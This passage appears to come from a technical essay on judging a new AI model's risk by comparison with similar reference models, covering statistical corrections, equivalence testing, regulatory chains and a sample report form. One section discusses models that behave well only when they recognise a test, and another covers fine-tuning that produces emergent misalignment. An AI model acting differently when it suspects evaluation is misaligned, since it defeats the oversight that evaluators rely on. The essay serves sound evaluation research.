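Two models can also be closely related even when their names don't show it. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and they knew of no public statement linking the two.

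These studies measured errors on individual questions, which are correlated partly because some questions are hard for every model. For a comparison set, the relevant correlation is between the amounts by which models' risk scores differ from what their content would predict. Until someone measures that, an evaluator can try several values. In the invented example, D and E had weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and counted as 1.8 models. If the correlation between them were 0.67, they would count as 1.2.

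Linguists have a similar problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Phylogenetic typology* (2021) describes the simplest remedy, which is to use one language from each family. An evaluator can likewise keep the best-matched model from each lineage, or divide one model's weight among several related models. Where developers haven't disclosed a model's lineage, tests can help identify it.

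Models from the same lineage are still useful comparisons because the new model may share their peculiarities. But it may also share their undetected flaws, which weakens Anthropic's argument from the clean records of its earlier models. If one flaw in Anthropic's methods could go unnoticed in every model, five clean records would be little better evidence than one.

### Equal scores for unequal conduct

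A test result may not mean the same thing for two models if one recognises tests more often. This was one reason why Anthropic didn't extend its 2025 safety case to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose two models each misbehave in 4% of test runs, and both behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. If the first recognises 10% of tests and the second recognises 50%, their rates in the remaining tests are:

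> first model: 4% ÷ 0.9 = 4.4%
>
> second model: 4% ÷ 0.5 = 8%

The second model is nearly twice as likely to misbehave when it doesn't identify the situation as a test. Matching on training compute or data wouldn't correct the resulting error, because it is in the measured outcome.

It is hard to know what recognition rates to use in the correction. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) counted how often models mentioned that they might be in a test. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, but it was slightly better at telling tests from real use when asked directly. A model can evidently recognise a test without mentioning it, so the number of mentions is a poor basis for the correction.

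It also matters why a model recognises a test. Souly and colleagues distinguish between a task that seems like a test and surroundings that seem artificial. If the task makes the model suspicious, it may be just as suspicious when it meets the same task in real work, so the test result may still be a fair guide. If the surroundings make it suspicious, the model could behave quite differently in real work. An evaluator should therefore report each model's results on recognising tests beside its risk score, and treat a low risk score with caution if the model often recognised tests.

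### How large a hidden difference would have to be

Nobody can measure an input that isn't in the record, but an evaluator can calculate how much it would have to matter to change the conclusion. The rough rule is the same as for recorded variables:

> bias ≈ effect of the hidden input × its imbalance

In the invented example, N scored 59 against a prediction of 57, so it exceeded its matched set by 2 points. Suppose the hidden input is practice at planning laboratory work, each standard deviation of practice adds 12 points to the risk score, and the matched set is one standard deviation above N. With the same amount of practice as N, the set would have scored 12 points lower, at 45, so N's like-for-like excess would be 14 points.

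If the set had less practice than N, the correction would go the other way:

| Effect per standard deviation | Set is 1 below N | Set equals N | Set is 1 above N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 points | −6 | 2 | 10 |
| 12 points | −10 | 2 | 14 |

Each figure is the like-for-like difference between N and the set. A negative figure means N is less risky than models with the same inputs.

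The evaluator can also calculate how large an imbalance in the hidden input would explain each result. At 12 points per standard deviation, an imbalance of 0.17 standard deviations would account for the 2-point excess, so the excess does not justify concluding that N is riskier than comparable models. The 25-point gap between N and F, the model with filtered data, is much harder to explain this way, because F would have to be about 2.1 standard deviations below N on the hidden input.

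The recorded variables give some idea of which figures are plausible. In the example, compute adds about 13 points per standard deviation and reinforcement-learning share about 8, so an effect of 12 means the hidden input matters about as much as compute.

The evaluator can estimate a plausible imbalance by pretending that a recorded variable is missing. If the compute figures were missing, the nearest unfiltered model to N on reinforcement-learning share would be D. D's compute is only 0.17 standard deviations below N's, a difference worth about 2 points. The error is small because compute and reinforcement learning tend to rise together in this example, so matching on one mostly matches the other. But the fine-tuning sets that cause emergent misalignment may be unrelated to anything in the record. Matching gives no protection against an input like that, so the evaluator should allow for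 a larger imbalance.

### Rosenbaum's bounds

Rosenbaum developed a more formal method for studies with many matched pairs. Suppose researchers match 20 models trained with a new recipe to 20 similar models trained with an old one, and the new-recipe model has the higher risk score in 16 pairs. If the recipe had no effect and the models in each pair had no hidden differences, the new-recipe model would score higher in 16 or more pairs about 0.6% of the time.

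The bounds allow for a hidden factor that made one model in a pair more likely than the other to get the new recipe. The symbol Γ (gamma) is the most by which this factor could multiply the odds. In the worst case, the same factor also determines which model scores higher. Even a recipe with no effect could then produce the higher score in each pair with a probability of up to:

> Γ ÷ (1 + Γ)

| Γ | Highest probability in each pair | Chance of 16 or more out of 20 |
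|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden factor) | 50% | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 67% | 15% |

A hidden factor that raised the odds by half would be just enough to make the result no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If developers tend to try new recipes on their most promising models, a factor of that size is plausible.

The method suits questions about a training change that many models might or might not have had. It also needs independent pairs, so 20 pairs from four lineages would count as far fewer than 20. It can't help an evaluator with one new model, because a single pair would come out in the same direction half the time by chance. That evaluator has to rely on the simpler calculation of effect times imbalance.

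### Training versions that differ in one input

Developers can do better by training two versions of a model that differ in only one input. Domingues and colleagues did this for 12 of their 13 datasets, training each control on the same prompts with well-behaved answers and using the same settings and random seed. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so the bad answers must have caused the increase in the other models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison between secure and insecure code in four large models, and alignment fell in all four after training on the insecure code.

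If the change is in post-training, both versions can start from the same full-size checkpoint, so in the earlier Kimi K2 example the second version would add compute equal to only about 9% of pretraining. A change in pretraining requires training from scratch, which developers usually do at a smaller scale. A model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens takes a hundredth of the compute, so two versions with three seeds each would use 6% of the full run's compute. But testing every combination of five yes-or-no inputs requires 32 versions, which would use 96% with three seeds each. Even for fine-tuning, Domingues and colleagues had the compute for only one seed for each of their 104 combinations, so they can't estimate how much their results would vary between runs.

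Small runs may also miss the effect altogether. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. A developer who tested the insecure code on an 8-billion-parameter model would probably have concluded that it was harmless. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they couldn't have seen a change above 200 billion. Their results ranged from almost no change in one model to more than half the possible increase in another, for reasons other than size.

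Anthropic faced this problem in its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers had tried to train misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and found that small changes to the normal training process didn't readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. But Mythos Preview was much more capable, which Anthropic said significantly limited its confidence that the finding would carry over.

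A training method that uses less compute can also distort the result. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, and one of their models, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed on any dataset. They suggest this may be because the add-on reached only part of that model's unusual design. If so, full fine-tuning might change the model much more.

Finally, evaluators should check that the models differ as described. Tang and colleagues used a public set of Pythia models that researchers had released for this kind of comparison. Some of the models supposedly had different starting weights, but Tang and colleagues found that they didn't, and had to train new models.

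Repeating a comparison at three or four model sizes shows whether the effect grows with scale. If it does, a null result from the smallest model is very weak evidence about the largest. Outsiders can run such experiments on open models, but for closed models they depend on the developer to train both versions and publish the results.

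## Using the result in a decision and renewing the comparison

A developer could use the prediction for N, the model in the invented example, to decide which tests to run first, to justify reusing evidence from D and E, or to skip N's biology evaluation. Evidence strong enough for ordering tests may be far too weak for skipping one, because wrongly skipping a test can do much more harm than running tests in the wrong order.

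### What a comparison can justify

| Decision | Cost of a wrong comparison | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests to run first, and how thoroughly | Some wasted time | A rough match, for which even a family name may do |
| Reusing earlier evidence, such as an audit of a related model | A change in behaviour may go unnoticed for months | Similar content, especially in post-training, and a few of the old tests repeated on the new model |
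| Skipping a test | Nobody may find the problem before release | Close matches on content, a reference model that took the test itself, and data that exclude any increase in risk above a limit fixed beforehand |

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn the EU Code's rule on similar models into company policy. If a new model is similar to a reference model on one risk, the developer runs lighter tests to confirm this, and may cut back on external evaluation and on monitoring after release. It still fully assesses every other risk and keeps watching for unexpected behaviour. METR doesn't present the document as its ideal policy, but testing a similar model lightly is much safer than not testing it.

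A comparison needs less support when it is used to justify more caution. D and E scored 55 and 61, which is reason enough to prepare extra safeguards for N before its evaluation is finished. If N then scored 30, the developer would have wasted some money. But if D and E had each scored 20 and the developer had skipped N's evaluation as a result, a wrong prediction could have led it to release a dangerous model, which it couldn't withdraw if the weights were open.

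### Testing for similarity

Finding no significant difference between two models does not show that they are similar. A test with few runs can miss even large differences, just as a significance test on compute missed the eightfold gap between N and its relatives.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first fixes the largest increase in risk that would be tolerable, called the margin, and then asks whether the data exclude anything larger. (Statisticians call the version that only looks for increases a non-inferiority test.) For a large number of runs, the calculation is:

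> upper limit on the increase = observed increase + 1.645 × standard error

If the upper limit is below the margin, the evaluator can conclude that the new model is not unacceptably worse, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong when the true increase is as large as the margin. The next table uses invented results for a reference model that takes a harmful action in 4% of runs, with a margin of 2 percentage points:

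| Runs per model | New model's rate | Significant difference? | Upper limit on the increase | Increase above 2 points excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | No | 14.3 points | No |
| 2,000 | 4.2% | No | 1.2 points | Yes |
| 20,000 | 4.6% | Yes | 0.9 points | Yes |

With 50 runs, the new model misbehaved five times and the reference model twice. That difference isn't statistically significant, but the new model's true rate could easily be several times the reference model's. With 20,000 runs, the new model was clearly worse, but the difference was smaller than the developer had decided to accept.

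If both models have a true misbehavior rate of 4%, about 1,200 runs per model give an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin. A 1-point margin takes four times as many runs. These figures assume independent runs, and 1,200 runs of the same 30 scenarios count as fewer than 1,200 independent ones.

Rare harms are much harder to rule out. A model that never misbehaves in 300 runs could still have a true misbehavior rate of about 1%, because the 95% upper confidence limit when no misbehavior is observed is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without misbehavior, and even that rate may be far too high if the harm is catastrophic.

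The margin should depend on how much harm is tolerable, not on how many runs the evaluator's budget allows. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* doesn't specify a margin, but it calls for companies to consider the historical accuracy of similar assessments when they set one. If a matching rule's past predictions were up to 8 points too low and the limit is 50, the evaluator should treat only predictions below 42 as evidence that a model is under the limit.

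An evaluator can test whether N is equivalent to D by running both models many times. Showing that N is equivalent to models with its inputs in general is much harder, because that takes many models, and more runs of D and E can't replace them. The rough 95% interval from D and E covered the whole 0 to 100 scale, so it can't show equivalence within any useful margin. Passing an equivalence test on one benchmark also provides little evidence about a risk that the benchmark doesn't measure.

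### How small steps add up

Suppose a developer compares each model only with the previous one, using the same 2-point margin. Five successive models, each 1 point worse than the last, could all pass, and the rate of harmful actions would rise from 4% to 9%. If the developer compared every model with the original instead, the third successor should fail because it would be 3 points worse.

Anthropic's 2025 safety case for Claude Opus 4 has limits of both kinds. The baseline for the fivefold compute limit moves with each covered model, so a developer could take three fourfold steps without reaching it:

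| Model | Gain over the previous model | Gain over Opus 4 | Within the fivefold limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First successor | 4 times | 4 times | Yes |
| Second successor | 4 times | 16 times | Yes |
| Third successor | 4 times | 64 times | Yes |

The limit on reasoning is three months of early-2025 progress, which Anthropic measures from Opus 4 itself. This limit would stop the chain sooner, probably at the first successor. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate it takes ten months to quadruple. Better methods shorten that time, but effective compute would have to grow 256-fold a year to quadruple in three months. The reasoning limit wouldn't help if the extra compute mostly improved something else, such as knowledge of biology.

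METR's example framework suggests lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and before the model gets new tools. A 64-fold increase in effective compute is six doublings, so the developer would run at least six rounds of tests. Each round checks the model against risk tiers that don't change when a new model comes out.

Developers should keep the original reference model so that they can test it again. Better tools and instructions may raise its score too, and comparing a new model with the old score would then exaggerate the change. Eventually every new model will be too different from the original to compare with it, and developers will have to run a full evaluation on a new model and use that model as the new reference.

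### Whether an exempt model can become a reference model

The EU Code doesn't say whether a company can use a model that qualified as "similarly safe or safer" as the safe reference model for its next model. For models released since the Code's publication, a reference model must have completed the full risk assessment process. The Code describes the tests that a company may skip for a similar model as "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process. This wording suggests that a model released without those tests hasn't completed the process and can't be a reference model.

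A company could reply that it did everything the Code required. The Code requires external evaluation "unless" the model is similarly safe, so an exempt model has arguably completed the process that applied to it. But the stricter reading fits the Code's purpose better, because the looser one would allow a long chain of models, none externally evaluated, starting from one released before July 2025. Each could be slightly more capable than the last.

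The looser reading would also delay corrections. If the first model in a chain lost its status, the company's six-month correction period would start for the second model, but might not start for the third until the second also lost its status.

Scheduled reviews would also become less frequent. A company must normally update its report to the AI Office every six months for its most capable models, but not for a model that is similarly safe on every identified risk. It must still update the report when something goes wrong, including when a similar model is involved in a serious incident.

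### What happened with medical devices

American regulators have decades of experience with chains like these. Most medical devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one or more devices already on the market, called predicates. Many predicates took the same route, and some chains go back to devices sold before 1976.

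*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) found 95 different devices in the ancestry of one problematic implant. It explains that clearance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) means only that a device is no less safe and effective than its predicate, and that many of the predicates had never been assessed. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. One of them, on sale before 1976, had 183. Public FDA records contained no clinical data for any of the 11.

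A chain of comparisons can be long even when each one looks simple. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* traced devices cleared in 2020 back to the earliest dates in the database, though many of those devices cited only one or two predicates. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* discusses how loose definitions allowed the FDA to clear heavily altered and even novel devices as equivalent to old ones.

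The best evidence that faults pass down these chains comes from recalls. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices with Class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 44.1% had used predicates that also had Class I recalls, and 48.1% later became predicates. ScienceBlog's *Loophole enables FDA approval of unsafe medical devices* reports that devices based on recalled predicates were more than six times as likely to have a Class I recall as those with recall-free predicates.

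Part of that gap may be confounding. Some kinds of device are riskier than others, so a device and its predicate may both fail even if the newer one did not inherit the older one's fault. The predicate's age also matters. MedTech Dive reports on a companion study in which devices citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled, while those citing older predicates had fewer recalls. A long record of safe use may therefore matter more than a recent match.

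Other evidence is more favorable to the 510(k) route. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, reviewed 28,556 devices and found that 97% of the recalled ones had come through 510(k), as expected for the most common route. But devices with premarket approval, which requires clinical trials, were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of 510(k) devices, and at 7.3 times the rate for high-risk recalls. Regulators reserve premarket approval for high-risk devices, so these higher rates don't mean that trials make devices more dangerous.

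Most devices cleared by resemblance are never recalled. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found that 6.2% of 3,194 devices had recalls and 0.3% had Class I recalls. Monitoring is still needed even after a thorough evaluation. In a study of 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval, most of the characteristics known before approval had no significant association with later recalls, as reported in RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*.

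The record supports checking a reference model's whole ancestry and withdrawing its status when a fault appears. The Code is stricter than the FDA about withdrawal. A recalled device can remain a predicate unless the FDA formally removes it from the market or a court finds against it, whereas under the Code a model can't be a safe reference if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

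The comparison with medical devices is limited in several ways. A developer can run an old model and a new one on the same tasks within days, while a hip implant may take years to fail, so AI developers can restart a chain much more easily. But a few thousand training examples can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, so similarity of design is probably weaker evidence for models than for implants. Recalls also mostly reflect faults in ordinary use, so they can't show how well the method would work against deliberate misuse or for harms to people who never used the product.

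### Baselines that move with the market

Estimates of added risk can drift, just as a chain of reference models can. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 position paper, separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

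Suppose 1% of attempts at some attack would succeed with the tools of 2023, and each of eight successive models raises the rate by half a percentage point. The eighth model adds only 0.5 points compared with the best model already available, but 4 points compared with the tools of 2023, which brings the success rate to 5%. An evaluator should report both figures to show the effect of the release and how much the danger has grown since 2023.

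Some companies also allow a competitor's behaviour to affect their own safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, found that at least six of the 13 company safety policies it examined referred to competitors' models in this way, explicitly or implicitly, as of October 2025. Under its policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the reasoning that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also press the US government to act. OpenAI's policy allowed a similar change only if OpenAI had rigorously confirmed the situation, announced the change and kept its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

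Such clauses have a reasonable justification. Safeguards cost money, delay releases and block some legitimate users. If an attacker can easily use an equally capable model without safeguards, one company's restrictions may do little good, and its staff could work on something more useful. The EU Code accepts similar reasoning about theft. It exempts models from its security requirements if they are less capable than one that anybody can download, so the exemption covers more models as open ones improve.

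For misuse, the argument assumes that attackers know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues doubt that these conditions usually hold. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, total harm grows with the number of people using poorly protected models. For loss of control, two models that each carry a 1% risk together carry a risk of nearly 2% if the risks are independent.

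Companies may also misjudge each other's models. A competitor's model may be less capable than it seems, or it may have safeguards that outsiders can't see. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter protections while still unsure whether the model needed them, and a competitor's model is harder to assess than a company's own. The comparison is most convincing for an open model, because the company can test the same weights that an attacker would use.

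If every company followed OpenAI's condition and judged the others correctly, safeguards could fall only to just above those of the least careful developer, though that level could still be very low. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues contrast these policies with a principle in European transport regulation, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That baseline also moves with the market, but it is meant to move only towards greater safety.

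### A report form

A written comparison should include the conditions under which it expires. The EU Code requires companies to list the foreseeable conditions that would undermine their case for a model's safety. Its example reasons for updating a report include further post-training, new tools, more test-time compute and incidents with similar models. The form below applies this to N. The evaluator fills in everything except the result before the full evaluation.

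| Entry | Model N |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which tests to run first, and whether to prepare the extra safeguards that the developer requires for scores above 50 |
| Question | What will N score in the full evaluation of biological misuse? |
| Unit | The weights of N's final snapshot without safeguards, with the same tools and number of attempts as D and E |
| Candidates considered | A, B and C from N's family; D, E and F from other families |
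| Exclusions | F, because its developer filtered out hazardous data. A, B and C get no weight because they used much less compute and reinforcement learning |
| Comparison set | D at 2/3 and E at 1/3 |
| Balance on compute (log10 FLOP) | N 26.6, set 26.57, standardised difference 0.06 |
| Balance on reinforcement-learning share | N 40%, set 40%, standardised difference 0 |
| Balance on filtering | No filtering for N, D or E, standardised difference 0 |
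| Effective number | 1.8, or 1.2 if the errors of D and E have a correlation of 0.67 |
| Prediction | 57 |
| Sensitivity | 54 to 57 when leaving out one model at a time; about 52 to 64 if D's compute is anywhere from 10^26.1 to 10^26.9 FLOP; below 50 if the set exceeds N by more than 0.58 standard deviations on a hidden input worth 12 points per standard deviation |
| Conclusion | N will probably score above 50. Prepare the safeguards now and run the biology evaluation first. Two comparison models are too few to justify skipping it |
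| Result, added afterwards | 59, so N needs the extra safeguards. The 2-point gap is no sign of an unusual hidden input, but doesn't rule one out |
| Expiry conditions | Further post-training of N; new tools or more test-time compute; release of the weights; a correction to the records of N, D or E; a serious incident with any of them; a better method of drawing out dangerous skills; or six months, whichever comes first. Compare any successor with D and E as well as N |
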